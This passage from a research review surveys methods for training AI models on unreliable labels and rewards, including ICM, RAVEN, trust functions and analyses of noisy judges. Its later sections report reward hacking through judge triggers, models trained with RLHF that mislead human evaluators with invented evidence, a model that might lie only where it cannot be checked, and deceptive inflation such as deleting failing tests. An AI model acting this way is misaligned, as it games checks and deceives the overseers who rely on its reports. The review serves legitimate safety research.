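ICM's labels also worked much better than equally inaccurate labels made by adding random errors to the true ones. This reverses the usual ranking, in which random errors do the least harm. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit how the model already represents the task, which makes them easier to learn from.

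Researchers also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic reported that the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons. Other Anthropic reward models judged the assistants in both experiments, so these results show only agreement with the company's existing standards.

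ICM can't find a concept that the model has no reason to consider. The researchers built a dataset in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, so a developer with unusual preferences still has to communicate them.

Simpler methods get most of the same benefit. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back in as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%. But when the training data grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, training on true labels gained around ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained much less or nothing. With that much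 data, true labels probably teach the model something new. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned on only 160 examples, so their comparison may underestimate how much a large set of correct labels on hard questions could add.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On the preference task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. They also found that the misconceptions task leaks label information, because its contradiction check groups answers that share the same true label. If the model recognizes one false answer in a group, it gets the others right automatically. The 90.9% in the table therefore depends partly on the true labels.

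### What if nobody knows the answers?

The main objection also applies to weak-to-strong training. People know the answers to the hard questions, so the model may have learned them in pre-training. Hase and colleagues suggest using private test sets or questions written after the model's training data was collected. These would rule out memorized answers, but the model could still have benefited from other text by people who can solve such problems.

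The blog task partly answers this, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% with its own labels. The bloggers had reported the true answers themselves, so nobody had to be good at the task to mark it. However, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the model with no examples, perhaps because of a better prompt. This suggests that the model already had the ability and needed little training to show it.

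Canavan and colleagues tested the objection more directly by adding difficulties that real tasks beyond human ability might have. For their easy-to-hard method, they trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to other tasks. They also tested several methods that use no labels. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. When the task was to judge whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

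Easy labels did have an advantage in detecting malicious computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The classifier trained on number comparisons ranked the safe sequence higher 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% with the 8B model. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped in some tests, but not reliably.

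These tests still can't show whether a model has learned "what is true" or "what experts believe", because most of the answer keys are based on expert beliefs. Questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as the result of an experiment that hasn't been run, would distinguish the two better. A developer could record the model's answers before anyone knows the result, then check whether training on easy questions made them more accurate.

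Leike points out a risk that would remain even after success on such questions. He calls relying on generalization without a way to check it a "leap of faith" and expects superhuman models to detect when developers are taking it. A deceptive model could answer honestly wherever developers can check and lie only where they can't. Leike would prefer to use generalization as one check among several, for example by comparing a model's claims with those of a copy trained to generalize from human labels.

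## Can unreliable labels be found and set aside?

Training only on questions the supervisor finds easy requires knowing which ones those are. Often nobody knows, because the supervisor labels every question and its wrong labels look just like its right ones. The developer then needs some other way to tell them apart.

### When unfamiliar inputs make the student worse

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied supervisors that label inputs unlike those they learned from. The supervisor, AlexNet, is an old image classifier that Burns and colleagues also used. It labelled photos with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on its labels ended up less accurate than AlexNet. With zoom blur, for example, AlexNet scored 16.0% and the student 14.7%, although true labels would have brought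 the student to 40.6%.

When the researchers trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Choosing the right supervisor therefore matters more when the data is unfamiliar, and the researchers' method, RAVEN, tries to do this without true labels.

RAVEN trains the student on a weighted average of several supervisors' predictions. At first the weights are equal, and the student trains only on inputs where all the supervisors agree. RAVEN then adds the remaining inputs and alternates between moving the student towards the weighted average and shifting weight towards the supervisors whose predictions best fit the student's.

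Suppose the student gives a photo an 80% chance of showing a deer and a 20% chance of showing a cow. The mismatch is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for a supervisor that confidently answers "deer" and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for one that confidently answers "cow". The supervisors with the smallest average mismatch over many photos receive more weight. This favours the best supervisor only if the student's predictions already tend to agree with that supervisor's, so Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined predictions resemble those of the best one.

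The table gives results with three supervisors. Scores are accuracies, except in the last row, which shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers after preference training to the same model's answers before it.

| Task | Average supervisor | One supervisor's labels | Equal weights | RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from new places, hospitals or years | 45.6 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 84.1 |
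| Ratings of reviews by new reviewers | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| US medical exam, after training on Indian exams | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| Harmlessness, after training on helpfulness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

RAVEN did best in every row, but its advantage almost disappeared on the medical exam, where the supervisors were apparently too weak for any weighting to help. On the image tasks, it did slightly better than training on the best single supervisor's labels (52.0% compared with 51.7%), though identifying that supervisor would require true labels.

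RAVEN usually gave the best supervisor the most weight. When it didn't, the supervisors' accuracies tended to vary more, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points compared with 5.2 when it succeeded. It may therefore fail when the choice of supervisor matters most, perhaps because several poor supervisors can outvote a good one.

RAVEN also doesn't identify where a supervisor's competence ends, because it gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. A version with separate weights for each image averaged only 50.1%, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fitting so many weights.

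### Does the student already know?

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) decide separately for each label whether to use it. (This is Hao Lang, not the Hunter Lang who co-wrote the theory tested on film reviews.) They train a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the student knows the answer. To make the classifier's training data, they check the student's answers to science questions from the ARC dataset against the correct answers.

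The classifier then scores questions from other tasks. If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions. For example, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the labels of similar questions average 0.9, the new label is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The table shows the PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters.

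| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Classifier trained but not used | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Commonsense reading questions | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the fourth column, the student learned to predict P(IK) but still trained on all the supervisor's labels. That alone accounts for most of the improvement in the first two rows, so much of the benefit there seems to come from extra training with true ARC answers. Choosing between labels contributed more than half of the gain only on the commonsense questions.

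The classifier must also work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often the classifier scored a question the student gets right above one the student gets wrong. Guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier did so 89% of the time on other science questions and about 80% on the two reading tasks, but 64% on a harder commonsense test and 48% on school maths. A classifier trained on the maths questions did so 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that P(IK) generalizes to some degree across tasks and difficulties, but on these figures a developer couldn't rely on it for hard problems of a new kind.

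Even a perfect P(IK) classifier would show only which questions the student can answer, not whether the supervisor's labels are right. Questions the student can't answer would still get the supervisor's label, however bad it is, and these may be most of the questions outside the supervisor's competence.

### Predicting when the supervisor is wrong

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, assess the supervisor instead. Their trust model is a small neural network that estimates whether a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations rather than the text of the question or answer. These activations are taken at the final token of the answer, when the supervisor has processed the question and everything it wrote.

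The method has three steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions with known answers, and the trust model learns to predict from the activations which of its answers are correct.
2. The supervisor labels new questions in the same format, and the trust model scores each label.
3. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, the trust model was trained on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and scored answers to five other multiple-choice tests. For maths, it was trained on easier problems than those it scored. For chess, the training and scoring puzzles came from the same source, so there was no shift. Within each row of the table, students were trained on the same number of examples.

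| Task | Supervisor and student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Maths (AIME) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Maths (MATH) | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
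| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The MATH row is the best evidence that the filter can matter. Unfiltered labels made the student worse, while trusted labels gave it about 90% of the improvement that true labels did. In the AIME row, unfiltered labels did nearly as well as trusted ones, but Qwen models are known to improve even with misleading rewards, so that row is weaker evidence about the labels.

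The general-knowledge results may be inflated. For the Qwen supervisor, the trust model ranked right answers above wrong ones over 99% of the time on three of the five tests, but only 85% and 76% of the time on the other two. MMLU's large training set contains questions from other tests, including those three, so the trust model's training data may have included the test questions.

Surprisingly, the 14B chess student did better with trusted labels than with true ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the labels on the selected puzzles with the true ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The filter therefore helped mainly by picking good puzzles to learn from. These tended to be easier, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so easiness doesn't explain the result for a student of this size.

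The researchers also trained a chain of chess models, from 0.6B up to 14B, in which each model learned from the trusted labels of the smaller one before it. The 14B model reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the 0.6B model supervised it directly and 39.1% when the chain used unfiltered labels. This worked where labelled puzzles were plentiful, and nobody has shown that it would work if each new model moved further from the data with known answers.

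The trust model depends on the format. When the researchers trained it on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time. Setting the cut-off can also require true labels from the new task. In the general-knowledge experiments, the researchers counted the supervisor's correct answers to decide how many labels to keep (up to 2,000). They also tried using 3,000 labelled puzzles to choose a cut-off for chess, aiming for at most 10% wrong labels. This cut-off met the target on other puzzles but kept only 16% of them. None of the thousands of cut-offs they tried had a statistical guarantee once they corrected for trying so many.

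### Two kinds of agreement in biology

In biology, someone who knows the result of an experiment may still not know whether each step in an explanation of it is sound. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) worked on predicting how suppressing one gene affects another in a given type of cell. They wanted a reward model that scores every reasoning step, but having experts label the steps would have cost too much.

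The supervisors were AI models. A 32B model judged each reasoning step under three different prompts. Smaller models continued from that step several times and approved it if enough attempts reached the true final answer. The 32B judge also saw that answer, so all the supervisors had an advantage they would lack on an open research question.

Chan and colleagues then sorted the steps by whether the supervisors agreed about the step itself and whether they tended to agree about the 20 most similar steps. Steps with both kinds of agreement made up about 62% of the labels, and training on these alone gave an F1 score of about 64% on a type of cell the reward model hadn't seen. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the real effects and reports few false ones.) Training on all the labels gave almost the same score.

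Selection here mostly reduces the amount of training. It doesn't reduce labelling, because the supervisors must label every step before anyone can measure their agreement. When the reward model chose among answers from a different model, training on all the data worked better than training on a selected subset (70.6% compared with 68.4% or 69.7%).

The supervisors disagreed about some steps but agreed about the neighbouring ones. These disputed steps trained a poor reward model on their own, but adding them to the most reliable group improved results on the new cell type. Even the steps that failed both tests sometimes helped, perhaps because a few were hard and informative rather than wrong.

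### What each method takes for granted

| Method | True answers needed for selection | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | None | Supervisors make different errors, and their combined view resembles the best one's |
| Selective training | Answers to questions from another task | The classifier still recognizes what the student knows on new tasks |
| Trust functions | Answers to related questions in the same format | Signs of error in the supervisor's activations stay the same |
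| Dual consensus | Final answers, but not labels for steps | Supervisors don't share the same mistakes |

Li and Cai proved that it's impossible to determine from unlabelled data alone which supervisor to trust, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. EM Posterior, the label-correction method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found, also relies on the student's initial judgements, which were too weak on a production model.

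Trust functions seem the most promising of these methods when the format is familiar and related answers exist, because a developer can test them on known answers first. RAVEN can work with less familiar formats and fewer related answers, but its failures are harder to notice.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose three reviewers label 100 programs as safe or unsafe, and a developer keeps only the unanimous labels. All three label 60 simple programs correctly. On 30 complicated ones, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The last 10 contain a vulnerability that none of the reviewers knows about.

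| Programs | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 simple | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 complicated | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 10 with the unknown vulnerability | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The filter keeps 81 programs, including all 10 with the vulnerability. The vulnerable programs' share of the training data rises from 10% to about 12%, so the filter has removed random errors but made the systematic error slightly more common. The student will train on labels that consistently mark this vulnerability as safe.

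AI supervisors share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models from different companies may still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI preference judges were about as correlated between providers as within them. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated.

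A model's agreement with itself doesn't reliably show that a label is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model's most common answer to a question was wrong much more often on harder benchmarks. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) endorses an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This removes weak majorities but still lets through wrong answers that win by a wide margin.

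The filter in the example also discards 19 of the 30 complicated programs. A majority vote would have labelled about 13 of those correctly and 6 incorrectly. Those 19 labels may well be worth keeping if the 6 errors are random, but perhaps not if they are systematic.

Real filters can discard far more. With the smallest Qwen supervisor in the maths experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust model kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems but only 14 of the 890 hardest, and just 3 of those 14 had correct labels. A student trained on this selection gets almost no useful examples of the hardest problems, so it has to generalize from easier ones, which has uncertain results, as described earlier.

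In the example, an expert who checked only the labels that the reviewers disagree about would never find the vulnerability, though a developer with a little expert time might naturally spend it on those labels. A random sample of 25 of the 81 unanimous labels would include at least one of the vulnerable programs about 98% of the time, but this helps only if the expert can recognize what the reviewers missed.

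## What happens when an unreliable judge gives the rewards?

Labels exist before training and don't depend on the student, so a developer can filter them in advance. Rewards come during training, when the judge scores answers the student writes. The student then writes more of whatever scored well, including any wrong answers the judge accepted.

A judge might approve every proof that ends in "as required", valid or not. If 1% of the invalid proofs in a fixed set end that way, the judge mislabels that 1%, and the share never grows. But if the same judge gives rewards during training, the student will eventually write the phrase by chance, get a reward for it, and write it more often. By the end of training, the judge might accept every invalid proof the student writes, even though the judge's standards haven't changed.

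### Three judges

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a judge's quality with one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. The lenient judge described earlier, who accepts 95% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.12.

J matters because methods such as GRPO compare a group of the student's answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table shows three judges in a case where half of the student's answers are correct. Each judge gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects.

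| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Average reward | Correct answers compared with average | Wrong answers compared with average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.25 | −0.25 | Learning |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | No direction |
| 60% | 80% | −0.2 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 | Training towards error |

The second judge can look good in a test even though its rewards give the student nothing to learn from. If the student is right 90% of the time, this judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time. The third judge is like the supervisor described earlier who was right only 30% of the time. Its verdicts contain information, but they tend to be the opposite of the truth.

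### Does noise only slow learning down?

Rad and colleagues derive how fast a student learns from such a judge. Theirs is a mean-field result, which means that it follows the average change and ignores the luck of individual samples. Let p be the probability that the student answers a given question wrongly. In the simplest version, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J/σ is the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers. The last factor is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because there is then little to compare.

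Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the student eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". If J is zero, p stays where it is, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1.

The delay can be long, though. With the first judge in the table, a student that starts with half its answers wrong needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect judge to reduce its errors to 10%, and about 3.6 times as many to reduce them to 1%.

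The result also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that training takes small steps and always uses fresh answers from the current student, that the student already gets the question right occasionally, and that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on its wording or subject. It also assumes no KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the student close to its original behaviour. With a KL penalty, the student settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, and a lower J reduces its final accuracy as well as how fast it learns.

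Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the real tests at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
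| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind, so the experiment can't confirm that all runs with a positive J would eventually reach the same result.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, wrongly accepted answers did more harm than wrongly rejected ones. The formula can explain this through σ. On a question the student gets wrong 87% of the time, a judge who accepts 70% of wrong answers gives most of its rewards to wrong answers. A judge who accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones gives few rewards, but they are reliable. By the formula, the student initially learns more than twice as fast from the second judge.

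### Three experiments that seem to disagree

Three papers seem to reach different conclusions about how much noise a student can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and reversed some of the test results. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put wrong answers in the answer key for maths problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, did the same for maths, science and puzzles about graphs.

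| Study | Student | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Flips all test results for a group of answers, with a new draw each time | Within 1 point of noise-free training at up to 20% noise, about 2 points lower at 30%, much lower from 40% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Uses the model's own wrong answers as the key | Accuracy 1.5% lower than with a correct key at 10% noise, 9.8% lower at 100% |
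| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Uses the model's own most common wrong answer as the key | Qwen still improves on maths and science at 70% noise; Llama, and Qwen on graph puzzles, degrade at 50% |

Plesner and colleagues used a mild kind of noise, which flips a whole group's results and so reverses every advantage in it. If this happens 20% of the time, the average training signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% as strong as without noise, and it still points in the right direction. A problem whose rewards are reversed once will probably get correct ones the next time. Flipping the results of individual answers instead can change which answers in a group look best. At 10% noise, this lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for group flips. All these scores come from only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise the true effect could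 plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, each wrong answer in the key stayed the same every time the student saw the problem, and it was an answer the student already tended to give. On average, the student received 149% more reward from the wrong key than from a correct one, because it could get rewards by repeating its own mistakes.

Correct answers never match a wrong key, so J is negative on these problems and the theory predicts that accuracy will fall. But after training on an entirely wrong key, the student did slightly better on first attempts at the test problems than before training. It did about as well as, or worse than, a student rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format, so it may have learned little besides the format. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

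Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. Of 600 questions with matching database queries, 372 had errors. Five models scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original queries than when trained on corrected ones. A supervisor working outside their competence might make similar errors. Zhu and Kang tried one noise-correcting training algorithm on these errors, and it didn't reliably help.

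Rahman and colleagues use almost the same kind of noise as Zhu and Kang but sound more optimistic, partly because they look at whether the student still improves, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a student trained on correct answers. A student can improve with 70% of its answer key wrong, even if every wrong answer makes the improvement smaller.

The student's pre-training matters too. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the correct ones, and its written reasoning often didn't support its answers, which suggests memorization. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama 3.2 3B base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by examples with full reasoning. After this training, the model improved even when 70% of the answer key was wrong. The training helped much less when the examples left out the reasoning.

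### Errors the student can exploit

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of unreliable rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. The most dangerous errors are systematic ones that the student can learn to trigger.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific mistakes into a judge for arithmetic problems. With a correct judge, the student model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the judge also accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger word was "python" instead, accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage.

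The damage depended on how often the student used the trigger at first and how much better than average the student scored when using it. Hard problems are therefore especially risky. A trigger that always earns a reward is barely better than an honest attempt on a problem the student solves 95% of the time, but it earns about ten times as much as an honest attempt on one the student solves 10% of the time.

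Suppose a judge makes no mistakes except that it accepts any answer containing a certain trigger, which appears in 1% of wrong answers at the start of training. Its J is then 0.99. If the student comes to use the trigger in every answer, the judge accepts everything and J falls to zero. Measuring J before training would not reveal this problem.

AI judges have many such triggers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the student's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of the ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

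Students also learn to avoid mistaken rejections. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, a student began answering in Chinese. This is much less harmful, since the answers can still be correct.

Some systematic errors do little damage because the student can't exploit them. Incomplete tests for Python programs raised one student's training reward by about 8 points but barely changed its accuracy on new problems. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the student.

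Overall accuracy is still a rough guide. In one of the studies, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the student worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. But judges catch fewer of a stronger model's mistakes, as the tests by Zhou and colleagues showed, so J may fall as the student improves during training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

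Plesner and colleagues saw what looked like exploitation when they replaced the program tests with AI judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers don't know what, if anything, the student was exploiting.

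Mixing in some true rewards can help, but they may need to be frequent. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct judge on every tenth step meant that learning which would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took a correct judge on every second step, and even then the student kept using the trigger. The broader evidence on defences is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model.

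### When the student supplies its own rewards

If no judge is available, a developer can reward the student for matching its own most common answer. Many of these rewards can be correct even when that answer is wrong. For example, if the correct answer is 12 but the most common one is 15, an answer of 7 or 9 still correctly gets no reward. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

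Longer training removes this protection because the student gives the same answer more and more often. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only models specialized in maths. Rewarding a student for being confident eventually failed in every setting they tried.

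Some outside checking can prevent the collapse. In one study, true answers to 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose which problems to check, but not when they picked them at random.

### When random rewards appear to work

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reported that random rewards could improve a model's maths. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they carry no information about which answers are right. They still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The effect was mostly specific to Qwen. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a newer maths competition.

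Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. Shao and colleagues suggest that this favours what the model already does often, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help Qwen with maths.
- **Leaked test problems.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
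- **The strength of the model.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to teach the model anything. Under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the answers are, and stronger models can benefit from this. The paper reports gains for models other than Qwen too.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it assumes that questions the model gets right only after training were leaked, so it is better evidence of how a model might retrieve leaked answers than of whether they leaked.

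These explanations could all be partly true. In any case, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with true rewards depend on the rewards being correct. Showing that an unreliable judge taught a student something therefore requires a control with random rewards, like the one described earlier, preferably run on more than one family of models and on problems newer than the models.

The effect of random rewards also depends on how they are randomized. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random numbers as the answer key, and it became 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. The student's answers almost never match a random number, so nearly all of them get zero reward. A coin flip rewards about half of them, which reinforces much more of what the student already does.

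Zhu and Kang also explain part of another surprising result in *Spurious Rewards*, that training on wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. They checked the supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker sometimes failed to recognize the right answer when it was written in a different form.

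### Do people become easier to fool?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training also makes a model better at fooling people. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs and got a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated how people check programs, since people in a pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

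People then judged 250 answers to each task from the models before and after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had written an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
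|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved them more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, people did worse than a coin flip after the model was trained. If about half the answers were correct, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17, and these people's verdicts would now train a student towards wrong answers.

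The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all three to five tests that people wrote for them. People spent slightly longer checking these programs than the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, it gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

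In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this shows what ordinary training does. They inspected the code for the passage task and found that the reward models never saw the passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, the student saw too little of the passage to determine the right answer. In their rerun, the student learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

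Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer student, let it reason first, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, the student learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the rewards rose. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

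The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They say that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person who has no time to read it.

The second point is reasonable for supervision outside competence, where the judge often lacks what it needs to settle the question. In the experiment, however, the student lacked it too, so on most questions it could learn little except how to sound convincing. The experiment shows that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, but it is weak evidence that this happens when the student could have earned its rewards by being right.

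### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a perfectly skilled judge can give bad rewards if they don't see everything the student did. Suppose a student has to fix a program, and the judge sees only the final report. The judge gives a reward of 1 if the student reports that all tests pass, and 0 otherwise. If honest attempts to fix the program succeed 60% of the time, they earn an average reward of 0.6, while deleting the failing tests always earns 1.

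*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of such cases and defines two ways training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the student makes its performance look better than it is, for example by deleting the tests. In overjustification, it goes to unnecessary trouble to make a good impression, for example by producing a long log to prove it did something the evaluator would have assumed anyway. The paper proves that under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce at least one of the two.

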